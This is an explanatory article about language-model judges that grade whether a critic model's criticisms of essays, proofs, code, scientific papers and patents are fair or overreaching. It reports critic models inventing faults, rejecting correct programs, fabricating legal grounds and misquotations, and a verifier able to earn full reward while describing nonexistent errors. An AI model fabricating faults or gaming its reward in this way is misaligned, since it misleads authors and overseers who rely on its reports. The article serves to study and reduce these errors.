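# Using language models to judge whether another model's critique goes too far

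## The author, the critic, the judge and the human raters

A language model can criticise an essay, a proof or a piece of code about as easily as it can write one. Many of its criticisms are right, but others describe faults that don't exist, exaggerate small ones, or require things the author never promised. One remedy is to have a second model decide which criticisms are fair, which researchers have tried in mathematics, programming and scientific peer review. The second model's verdicts can determine which criticisms the author has to answer and when to stop revising.

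The author model writes the work, though a person can also do this. The critic looks for faults and returns a list of critique items, each a single criticism of one aspect of the work. The judge grades each item as fair or overreaching. Human raters grade a sample of the same items, and the judge is measured against their verdicts, called the reference ratings. Papers use different names for these roles. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for proving theorems, calls the critic a "verifier" and the judge a "meta-verifier". *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system at Netflix, uses "judge" for the critic and "meta-judge" for the model that checks the critic's reasons.

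### One argument, five criticisms

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of short texts, many of them philosophical, and graded them by hand. One text is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts, which many philosophers think is impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. Its conclusion is that, clearly, Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Suppose an author model had written this argument and a critic had returned the five items below. Items 1 and 2 are shortened from the dataset, and the other three are hypothetical.

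| Item | What the critic alleges | Correct classification | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first premise already contains an "ought" | Overreaching: the premise only reports a belief | Fair |
| 2 | The second premise is a moral claim in disguise, since it makes Aunt Dahlia's moral opinions binding | Fair | Fair |
| 3 | The text offers no general theory of moral obligation | Overreaching: it never set out to | Overreaching |
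| 4 | "Clearly" is a little strong for a disputed question | Fair, and minor | Fair |
| 5 | The text does not say who Bertie and Madeline are, so nobody can assess the argument | Overreaching: the omission is real and harmless | Overreaching |

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, actually made the judge's mistake on item 1. It graded the critique as fully correct and very strong because the belief reported in the premise has an "ought" in it. But a premise can report that someone holds a moral belief without making a moral claim. Three expert raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave item 2 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but they also consider it a fairly typical kind of mistake, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion after very little thought.

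Items 1, 2 and 4 now go back to the author model. To meet item 2, it has to drop or at least weaken its claim to have derived a moral conclusion from facts. It also softens "clearly" and rewrites the first premise, which had nothing wrong with it. The critic then reads the new version and the cycle repeats. This cycle is called a refinement loop, and the condition that ends it is the stopping rule. A simple stopping rule would be to halt once the judge rejects every item the critic raises.

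Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran a loop of this sort on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A model writes a proof, and a verifier checks it step by step and produces a bug report. An optional review removes any reported bugs that aren't real. The model then corrects the proof, and the verifier checks it again. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes all five verification runs. With each of three leading models, it solved five of the six problems, while the same models scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when they picked the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang offer only qualitative observations about how good the verifier is, so the gain can be credited only to the pipeline as a whole.

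In a loop of critique and revision, a single criticism goes too far when it alleges more than the work deserves. The loop itself goes too far when it keeps revising after the work has stopped improving, which can happen even if every criticism is fair. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), a model repeatedly revised scientific abstracts. It made most of its edits in the first few rounds, and later rounds mostly made small surface changes. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports worse results for a model that revised its own answers to test questions up to five times. A single revision added almost nothing or did harm, and further passes brought diminishing returns.

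The judge connects the two meanings of going too far, because its rulings on individual criticisms affect when the loop stops. If it approves bad criticisms, as with item 1, the loop always has something left to fix and keeps running. If it dismisses good ones, the loop stops with faults still in the work. Netflix's system, which writes one-sentence reasons for recommending a title, can make both errors, although there one model both criticises and decides. It may retry a good sentence or let a bad one reach viewers. Kong and colleagues drop a sentence after three retries, so wrongful rejections can't keep the loop running forever.

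The quality of a criticism does not fully determine whether it helps. When the author model disagrees with a reported bug, Huang and Yang encourage it to rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding, so even a mistaken report may lead to a clearer proof. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which concerns web pages that models build and repair, a critic correctly noticed that a page gave users no sign that they had liked an item. The revision that followed broke the like counter, which had been working, and grading the criticism could not have prevented this.

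### What counts as overreach

An item overreaches if it alleges a fault that is not there (item 1 above), overstates how serious a fault is (item 5), or demands something outside the work's purpose (item 3). The test is whether the content of the criticism fits the work, so it doesn't cover much of what people dislike in a review.

A critique's tone doesn't determine whether it goes too far. Item 2 would still be a fair criticism if it were worded rudely, as "This premise is a cheat", and item 1 would still be wrong however politely it was put. In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a broader category. Experts read reviews of papers on language technology and marked a sentence as "deficient" if it misread the paper, was offensive, lacked constructive feedback or named a weakness without evidence. That makes sense for a conference chair, who has to deal with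 rude reviewers as well as mistaken ones. But "deficient" shouldn't be taken to mean "overreaching", because an offensive or unsupported sentence can still be true.

A correct but trivial point is harder to classify. Item 4 is fair because the critic offers it as a small matter of wording, but the same remark would overreach if offered as grounds for rejecting the argument. The judgment depends on how much weight the critic puts on the point, and the judge has to guess if the critic doesn't say. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, dealt with this by asking their questions in a fixed order. Their 45 scientists rated 2,960 single criticisms from human and machine reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A rater first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, the rater judged how significant it was, and if it was at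 least marginally significant, the rater then judged whether the evidence was sufficient. False and trivial criticisms therefore receive different labels.

Overreach is also different from a wrong overall verdict. A critic may correctly reject a flawed proof for reasons it has made up. Shao and colleagues saw this danger when training their verifier. They rewarded it for matching experts' scores, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while describing errors that did not exist. They therefore trained the meta-verifier to check whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. After they added its grades to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself graded that quality, so the figures are weaker evidence than expert grades would be.

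Another drawback of using overall verdicts as a yardstick is that people disagree about them. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

A criticism that finds the right place but explains the fault badly does not fit the definition neatly. For *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) collected model-written criticisms of AI agents that handle customer-service and coding tasks. Their annotators could call a criticism "spot on", say that the critic should not have flagged anything, or choose a middle label for criticisms of this kind. If the bad explanation leads the author to fix the wrong thing, it has much the same effect as an invented fault. Kong and colleagues tune their critic against such cases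 because its stated reason becomes the instruction for the next draft. Anyone writing instructions for a judge has to decide how to classify these criticisms.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Once human raters have classified a set of items, every verdict by the judge has one of four outcomes.

| | Judge flags the item | Judge lets the item stand |
|---|---|---|
| Raters: overreaching | Overreach caught | Overreach missed |
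| Raters: fair | Fair item wrongly dismissed | Fair item cleared |

The catch rate is the share of overreaching items that the judge flags (the top row of the table), and the clearance rate is the share of fair items that it approves (the bottom row). In the example, the judge flagged items 3 and 5 but missed item 1, so its catch rate was two in three. It approved both fair items, so its clearance rate was 100%. Statisticians call these rates sensitivity and specificity, with overreach as the thing to detect. A judge can get a 100% catch rate just by flagging everything, or a 100% clearance rate just by approving everything.

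The base rate is the share of all items that overreach, three in five in the example. It depends on the critic and the work, and it varies a good deal among real critics. When it is low, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how good the judge is. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models assess machine-written comments on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Only about 7.5% of the comments that humans had checked were invalid. Most of the models approved more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those two rates would be right on about 91% of the comments (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25), while a judge that approved every comment would be right on 92.5%.

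Readers who consult the papers need to check which class each one treats as positive. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain and colleagues count valid comments as positive, so their true positive rate (above 96%) is the clearance rate as defined here, and their true negative rate (below 25%) is the catch rate. Kong and colleagues grade recommendation texts rather than criticisms, but they also count a pass as positive, and "specificity" in their paper means the share of bad texts that the model rejects. A reader who assumed that bad comments were the positive class would think the models in *Beyond Consensus* caught nearly all of them, when they missed most.

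Neither rate includes faults that the critic never mentioned. Pisupati and colleagues had annotators review only agent runs in which some model had flagged at least one error, because reviewing the others would have meant searching for errors from scratch. A judge could score perfectly on such data even if the critic had missed the worst fault in the work.

### Why a model does the judging

Models are used as judges mostly because people are slow and there is a lot to check. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study needed 469 hours, about nine and a half minutes per criticism. The *Counsel* annotators took 20 to 30 minutes for each agent run. Netflix's experiments produced hundreds of thousands of texts a week, and AAAI-26, an artificial-intelligence conference, ran machine reviews on all 22,977 of its main-track submissions. If each of those reviews had contained about four criticisms,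 as the machine reviews did in Kim and colleagues' study, checking them at the scientists' pace would have taken about 15,000 hours. Models have also graded human critics in bulk. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model sent feedback on more than 20,000 reviews at another conference, ICLR 2025, partly to reduce vague criticism.

Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported issue, as the judge does, is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. The judge can still be wrong, as the verdict on Aunt Dahlia's first premise shows, so it needs its own test, called meta-evaluation. Researchers run the judge on items that human raters have already classified and compare the two sets of verdicts, often with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance agreement. Asking users whether they liked the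 criticism can't replace this test, because a review can seem useful and still contain false items. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports strong support for the machine reviews in 5,834 survey responses on the AAAI-26 pilot, but the respondents also chose whether to take part.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to answer a question, criticise the answer, say yes or no to whether a criticism was valid and helpful, and revise the answer in response. This is nearly the whole setup described in this section. Also at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) presented CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also produced nitpicks and invented bugs much more often than they did, and longer critiques were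 more likely to contain them. Raters answered a single question covering both problems, so the study cannot distinguish nitpicks from invented bugs. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "LLM-as-a-Meta-Judge" (LLM for large language model) for a model that compares two of its own judgments and picks the better one.

"Meta-judging" has since become the usual word, and *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys the work. In their account, an ordinary judge receives a prompt and some answers and returns a score or a ranking. A meta-judge also receives the judge's evaluation, which it confirms, corrects or criticises. The literature is thin, and their summary of results rests on four studies. One of these reports a gain in precision of over 15% on JudgeBench, a collection of difficult judging tasks, from having several models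 score each judgment, but it used only 350 judgments. Most of this work grades scores or preferences between answers, so it bears only indirectly on whether a single criticism is fair. Silva and colleagues are wary of using one model to check another. They argue that the models share biases and that meta-judging mostly checks whether an evaluation is consistent with itself, not whether it is true.

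## How model critics overreach, and how often

The errors a judge has to catch depend on the critic. Kim and colleagues have the fullest record of these errors, because the scientists who graded the criticisms often also wrote down what was wrong with them. The critics were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the manuscript, the supplementary files and the authors' code, and could search the web except for the publisher's site, where it might have found the published reviews. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper. The scientists also picked the best and the worst of the journal's own reviewers for each paper.

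| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The significance and evidence scores cover only criticisms that got past the earlier questions. To pass all three tests, a criticism needed the top grade for significance.

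All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones tended to matter more. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. Kim and colleagues regard the five-item limit as a stricter bar for the models, but it probably also helped them by keeping weaker points out of their reviews. Human reviewers had no limit and made 8.8 criticisms on average, against 4.2 for the models, which left more room for comments on typos and side issues.

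The share of incorrect items, 14% to 18%, differs from the base rate of overreach because it includes criticisms that the raters found unclear and leaves out true criticisms that exaggerate a small problem. Raters gave about one in ten of the models' correct criticisms the lowest grade for significance, which meant that the review would be better without them. Together with the incorrect ones, these make up roughly a quarter of all the machine criticisms. Some of that quarter may be fair, since the critic may have presented trivial points as trivial. But a correct and significant criticism can still demand too much, and none of the three ratings measures how much a criticism demands.

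A judge also should not distrust a criticism for being original. About a quarter of the machine criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the raters found 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the rest.

### True criticisms with the wrong weight

Among the scientists' written comments, Kim and colleagues found 260 that named a specific weakness of the machine reviews, and sorted them into 16 categories. The largest, with 54 comments, covers reviews that failed to account for what a field accepts as normal. Another 46 comments concern demands that were too harsh, unrealistic or outside the paper's scope, and 37 concern material wrongly described as missing from the paper. Smaller categories include nitpicking (16), misunderstood technical terms (13), evidence that appeared only after the manuscript (9), limitations that the authors had already admitted (6) and misquoted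 or invented quotations (5).

About half of the 260 comments are complaints about weight or scope, and about a fifth that the critic misread or overlooked something in the paper. These proportions are rough. Experts didn't have to comment on individual criticisms, so the counts reflect what they chose to mention. One scientist's general remark about missing field knowledge also appears three times, once for each model.

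One example from the largest category involves a paper from LHCb, an experiment at the particle-physics laboratory CERN. The physicists had fitted a curve to their data, with some of its parameters taken from simulations. GPT-5.2's critique was that outsiders could not reproduce the result because the paper omitted the values of those parameters and the full statistical model. The expert agreed that the information was missing but judged the comment irrelevant to this paper, because CERN keeps that information internally and nobody expects authors to publish it. Kim and colleagues classify the criticism as accurate in content but wrong in severity.

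However, a judge that dismissed every criticism a field usually ignores would protect the field's bad habits along with its sensible ones. In some comments in the same category, experts accept the criticism and blame the field. One wrote that the practice at issue was "Unfortunately, still common for physics community", and another doubted that machine-learning researchers still care much about statistical rigour. The CERN criticism would be fair as a remark on how particle physicists publish, but it overreaches by demanding that this one paper do things differently.

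In the second example, the critic, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed an ecology paper on how biodiversity responds to farm yields. The paper projected species losses of up to 89%. The critique was that the underlying statistical models were too weak for global projections, because yield and the other measured factors explained only 5% to 36% of the variation (an R² of 0.05 to 0.36). The expert replied that the critic did not understand how hard ecology is and that an R² of 0.36 is impressive. The numbers in the critique were right, but its standard for a weak model was wrong for a field that observes wild populations across many separate studies.

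The expert's reply answers only part of the criticism, though. The expert defends the top of the range but does not mention the 5% at the bottom, and the ecologists had conceded that their models did not fully meet their assumptions. A request to state the uncertainty around the 89% figure would have seemed fair.

Experts sometimes made this distinction when judging criticisms of a single paper. GPT-5.2 objected that a study of bacterial communities called its central relationship "universal" after testing only one set of species. The expert said that specialists would not read this as a claim to a universal law, but still judged the request for clearer limits "harsh, but correct". GPT-5.2 also objected that the experimenters kept adding the invading species throughout the test, and suggested a further experiment that introduced it only once. The expert called this objection too harsh because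 the authors had not claimed that their result was universal. The authors could have addressed the first objection by rewording a sentence, but the second would have required new laboratory work.

A criticism can be fair even when the authors can't fix the problem. One neuroimaging paper used gene-expression data from healthy donors to explain brain abnormalities in patients, and Claude Opus 4.5 called this invalid. An expert agreed that the criticism was accurate but considered it unconstructive because the authors could not realistically fix the problem. The criticism is fair as a request to state what the existing data can't show, but it goes too far if it requires new data.

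Claims that something is missing are easier to settle. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality paper ignored a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution in China, but the paper had an equation and several lines of text on correcting that bias. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that a brain-imaging paper did not describe its imaging methods, but the paper did describe them, without a separate heading. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the amount of material. When an agent has read more than it can hold, it summarises what it has read and loses details. They did not test this explanation separately, and the missing heading in the brain-imaging paper suggests that length is not the only cause.

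The survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* found the same mixture of strengths and faults. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the machine reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for finding technical errors. But they also rated the machine reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22). Respondents reported these faults even though the AAAI-26 system had a self-critique stage that checked each draft review for unsubstantiated claims and inconsistencies with the paper.

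### Avoiding overreach by saying less

A critic can avoid overreach by raising only its safest points, but it may then miss other good criticisms. Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off with PeerReview Bench, an automated test on 78 papers. Precision is the share of a critic's items that are correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' good criticisms that the critic also raises. With a limit of five items, GPT-5.4 had the highest precision of twelve models, 93.8%, but its recall was only 26.6%. Gemini 3.0 Pro had 53.4% precision and 37.7% recall. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best balance, with 75.5% precision and 38.4% recall.

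Making few criticisms doesn't guarantee precision, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro made even fewer than GPT-5.4, 3.3 per paper against 3.6, yet its precision was 59.6% and its coverage 13.9%. The trade-off between precision and coverage also depends on how many criticisms a model is allowed to make. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 up to fifteen, it made 7.4 per paper, its coverage rose to 42.3% and its precision rose slightly, to 95.5%. Much of its earlier low coverage had come from the limit and from its tendency to make few criticisms.

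Other critics run out of good criticisms sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 made 18.6 criticisms per paper in OpenAIReview, a public reviewing tool, and 4.7 per paper in Kim and colleagues' own five-item setup. The OpenAIReview reviews had about four times as many criticisms but covered only slightly more of the good human ones (41.0% instead of 39.0%), and their precision was lower (57.6% instead of 71.5%). The two tools also differ in ways other than length.

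The precision figures are useful for ranking critics but much less useful as error rates, because a model grades the criticisms. The scientists had passed 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three tests, while the benchmark puts its precision at 88.9%. The two figures are 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The sets of papers differ slightly, but probably not enough to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap. The gap appears even though models agree with a scientist's individual ratings about as often as a second scientist does. GPT-5.4's precision of 93.8% therefore doesn't mean that an expert would object to only 6% of its criticisms.

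### Correct programs and allowable patents

Overreach is easier to identify in a critique of a short program than in one of a scientific paper, because tests can show whether the program works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took over 700 programming tasks from three public collections and paired each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged, without running any code, whether a program met its task's requirement. Almost any fault they alleged in a correct program was invented, with possible exceptions where the task's wording allows a second reading.

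The wording of the prompt made a large difference to how often models rejected correct programs. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in the HumanEval collection and 35.9% in MBPP. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected program, those rates rose to 73.2% and 87.9%. On MBPP, the longer prompt led GPT-4o to accept about 19 fewer faulty programs but reject 267 more correct ones. The other four models rejected 35% to 75% of the correct MBPP programs with the short prompt and 40% to 88% with the long one. Asking for an explanation without a corrected program had mixed effects, and Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs under that prompt.

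The experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes critics worse. The long prompt asks for the verdict first, so the explanation can't inform it. The prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix only if the answer is no, which may suggest that there is something to fix. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current critics. The warning about prompts is more likely to still apply, especially in refinement loops, where the critic is usually asked to find faults and propose fixes. A false rejection there can lead the author model to abandon a correct answer.

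Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. Of these, 48.2% alleged a logic error, often without an example that would show it. Another 14.1% added a requirement that the task did not contain, 13.2% alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" where "less than or equal to" belonged, and 11.7% rested on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style, speed or numerical precision were rare. The reviews of scientific papers instead gave too much weight to true observations. The difference comes partly from the question the critic is asked, since a critic that can only answer yes or no cannot call a fault minor.

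Shao and colleagues worried that a critic might reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, and the same happens with code. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation described the visible failure accurately in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the collection, but identified the type of bug in only 58% to 71%. In one example, a loop stopped at the wrong number, and the critic described this as missing logic. GPT-4o also judged whether the explanations matched, so the figures are approximate.

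Jin and Chen tried to overturn false rejections by running the critic's proposed fix. Their filter tests both the original and the corrected program. If the original passes and the fix either changes nothing or breaks something, the filter reverses the rejection. Across the five models, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though the models accepted slightly more faulty programs in most settings. The filter relies on the collections' own tests, and a team that already has good tests has less need of a critic's opinion. The method also can't check critiques of work that can't be run, such as a philosophical argument.

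Patent examination falls between code and science, since the law lists the grounds for refusal but applying them takes judgment. In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models write examiners' reports for 480 recent American patents and compared these with the real examiners' decisions. They describe a "hyper-critical bias" in which the models often invented conflicts with earlier inventions when an application deserved approval. GPT-5-mini, one of the strongest models tested, matched the examiner's decision only about half the time.

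The models also cited legal grounds that the examiner had not raised. Wang and colleagues put this fabrication rate at 72.8% for subject matter that the law excludes from patents, 60.0% for unclear or inadequate descriptions, and just under 48% each for lack of novelty and for obviousness. Despite their harshness, the models missed 48.8% of the real problems with excluded subject matter, but only 7.6% of the real obviousness problems. The comparison assumes that the examiner raised every valid ground, though a busy examiner may have missed some, and the models were mostly small or inexpensive. Still, many of the fabricated conflicts with earlier inventions should be easy to expose, because a judge can check what the earlier invention contains.

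### A saved note that makes a critic harsher

How often a model overreaches can change with what its memory contains about the user, as *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) showed. In a first session, a user described a setback that lenient feedback had caused, such as a failed exam, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. The model saved a note about the user, which the software loaded in a new session. The user then submitted a short argument and asked for a brief comment.

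The researchers tested five Claude models on 40 sound arguments. Without a note, the models alleged a flaw in at most 4% of the arguments. With a note, four of the five did so in 46% to 65%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from about 1% to 60%, and Claude Fable 5, a more recent model, reached 54%. All five also gave lower grades to fully correct olympiad proofs. GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, changed only slightly.

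One of the arguments was a business proposal, which said that customers' preferences lie on a spectrum, so the company need not choose between old and new customers. Without a note, Claude Opus 4.7 praised the proposal for rejecting a false choice and mentioned weaknesses such as vague evidence. With a note that called for "Rigor over reassurance", the model said that rejecting this choice was a straw man, because nobody had proposed it. That label doesn't fit, since a straw man distorts an opponent's position and this argument has no opponent. Liang and colleagues tried ten notes, and the model alleged a flaw in this argument with every one.

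The arguments were identical in both conditions, so the jump from 1% to 60% came from the note. Some of the harsher comments may still have been fair, because the proposal is vague and a user who wants rigour might like to hear so. The evidence that the 40 arguments are sound also comes from two models, which passed all of them and, with the same prompt, flagged 37 and 36 of 40 fallacious ones.

Asking for gentleness causes the reverse problem, in which the critic misses real errors. When the saved note came from a user who had asked for kindness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%. Liang and colleagues designed their conversations to provoke such effects, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The results do suggest measuring a critic's base rate with the instructions and saved notes it will have in practice.

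### Kinds of overreach and tests for them

A judge can check many of these errors against the work itself. Some tests in the table below follow published proposals. Jin and Chen suggest that a critic should cite the exact requirement a program breaks and give an input on which it fails. Kim and colleagues released a reviewing tool that rates severity against the limitations a manuscript admits and can filter out sources newer than a chosen date.

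Field norms are the hardest to test, because the judge may have no more knowledge of, for example, particle physics than the critic does. Asking a second model helps only partly. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one model with each criticism from another model on the same paper, 20.9% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Models that make the same criticisms may well have the same gaps in knowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts. Examples of accepted work from the field would give the judge a firmer basis for comparison.

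| Kind of overreach | Example | Test for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fault | A "logic error" in a correct program | Ask for one concrete case in which the work fails, and check it |
| Present material called missing | A bias correction that the paper sets out in an equation | Search the whole work for it, including supplements and passages without headings |
| Misreading or misquotation | A quotation that the paper does not contain | Find the passage, figure or table and compare it with the critic's account |
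| Added requirement | A condition that the programming task never set | Find the sentence in the task that imposes the requirement |
| Ignorance of field norms | Calling an R² of 0.36 weak in ecology | Compare with accepted work of the same kind, then ask whether the conclusion still holds |
| Demand beyond the work's scope or means | New gene-expression data from patients | Find the claim that needs the extra work, and ask whether narrowing that claim would be enough |
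| Inflated trifle | A small mismatch between code and text, treated as a serious flaw | Ask which conclusion would change, and compare the answer with the severity the critic assigned |
| Limitation already admitted | A weakness that the authors discuss themselves | Check whether the criticism adds anything to what they concede |
| Hindsight | A study that appeared after the manuscript | Compare the dates |

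## Writing the rubric for judging a critique

Two people may disagree about whether a criticism goes too far because one is checking whether the fault exists and the other is checking whether it matters. A rubric separates these questions and defines the possible answers to each. It applies to one criticism at a time, so someone first has to split the review into individual criticisms.

### Splitting a review into items

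Kim and colleagues split the human reviews into items by hand, at bullet points and words such as "First" and "Second". They had the model critics write separate items from the start, each with a main claim followed by quotations and comments. To decide whether two items made the same point, they distinguished the part of the paper being criticised from the criticism itself. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, they have made different criticisms of the same figure.

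An item may still contain several claims. One reviewer asked for the number of observations behind each analysis, given in a consistent place. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rejected this criticism because the manuscript usually gave the numbers. Both experts accepted it because the manuscript didn't give them in a consistent place. Kim and colleagues call this mistake the partial-evidence trap, in which the judge finds something that answers part of a criticism and dismisses all of it. Of GPT-5.4's 54 errors about correctness on items where the two experts agreed, 41 were of this kind. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge list the claims within an item and check each one.

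*ReviewScore* (2025) takes this further by splitting a criticism into its premises, including unstated ones. It classifies a criticism as "misinformed" if any premise about the reviewed paper is false, and a question as misinformed if the paper already answers it. Human annotators judged 15.2% of the criticisms and 26.4% of the questions in a sample of conference reviews to be misinformed. The standard is strict, since one false side remark makes a criticism count as misinformed even if it identifies a real fault.

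Splitting can also weaken a good criticism. Suppose a text argues that either X or Y would establish its conclusion, that each independently has a 50% chance of being true, and that the conclusion is therefore 75% likely. Refuting X alone lowers this to 50%, which removes a third of the support, while refuting both removes all of it. A judge who saw the two refutations separately would consider each a moderate criticism, even though together they defeat the argument. Cooper and colleagues treat such a joint attack as a single issue. A splitter should likewise keep claims together when they defeat an argument only in combination.

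### The cascade

These are Kim and colleagues' three questions, with the answers that a rater could give.

| Question | Possible answers | When the rater answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the main point correct and clearly stated? | Correct, or not correct if there is even slight doubt about any aspect of it | Always |
| Does it address a significant aspect of the paper and help to improve it? | Significant; marginally significant (worth keeping, such as a typo); not significant (better removed) | If the item is correct |
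| Do evidence or concrete reasoning support it well? | Sufficient, or requires more | If the item is correct and at least marginally significant |

The order saves work and spares raters from judging how important a non-existent fault is. But it also discards information, because a false attack on the main result, a false complaint about a comma, and a criticism that is merely unclear all get the label "not correct".

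The model judges were prompted to accept an item if its core concern was valid, even if a supporting claim was wrong, while the scientists were told to reject an item if they had even slight doubt about any aspect of its main point. A model and a scientist who both followed their instructions could therefore give different labels to a criticism with a sound core and a wrong detail. Anyone comparing a model judge with human raters should give both the same wording.

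A model may not follow even clear instructions. Under the prompt, a criticism could be significant without threatening a paper's validity, yet GPT-5.4 still often marked criticisms down because fixing the problem would not change the core result. The prompt also required only evidence that someone could check. One reviewer objected that a method had been validated on only 20 of 1,000 ionic liquids and asked for at least 20%. GPT-5.4 faulted the reviewer for not justifying the 20%, but both experts thought the evidence sufficient. The reviewer had shown that the sample was small, which anyone could verify, and exactly how large it should have been was a separate question.

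### Seven scores for an argument

Cooper and colleagues wrote their rubric for arguments about questions with no agreed answer, such as many in ethics. Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false | Nothing | Everything |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | Not at all | Completely |
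| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | None of it | All of it |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | Hardly at all | Well |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to an argument | None of it | All of it |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one issue | Several independent issues | One issue |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | It poses no real problem, or makes no sense | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

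To get the overall score, raters start with strength multiplied by centrality, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. A critique that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends starts at 0.25. Raters then adjust the score for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

Cooper and colleagues use only the product of centrality and strength when they compare raters or test models, because raters can divide the same judgment between the two factors in different ways. Suppose a critic says that a voting system is bad because it fails an extremely important criterion, and the system does fail it, but the criterion matters little. One rater may see a failed attack on something central and another a successful attack on something peripheral, yet both can agree on how much damage the critique does. In a real critique of approval voting, in which voters may support as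 many candidates as they like, one rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave 0.34 and 0.94, so the products were 0.34 and 0.32.

Correctness is a separate score because a critique can be entirely true and still worthless. If a text claims only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, a critique saying that the first system elects more extreme candidates may be true, but it gets 0 for centrality because the text never said that the system was better overall. Conversely, a critique with one sound argument and nine bad ones gets a low score for correctness, but usually the same product as the sound argument would get alone.

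A critique should also score higher for showing that a claim is false than for calling it unjustified. One that says only "The position does not justify its claims" should generally score 0. Naming the unjustified claim helps a little, but the critique's strength should still be rated low unless the claim was already suspect. Every argument leaves something unproved, so a critic can make this complaint without knowing anything about the subject. The rule suits philosophy better than experimental science, where authors are expected to give evidence for their results. The prompt for Kim and colleagues' judges accordingly treats a specific omission as sufficient evidence when the criticism is that something is missing.

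The rubrics also treat mixed critiques differently. If the critique with nine bad arguments went through the cascade as one item, a strict rater would reject it along with its good argument. Cooper and colleagues' product would preserve the good argument, but anyone who looked only at that number would miss the bad ones. Splitting the critique into separate arguments first avoids both problems.

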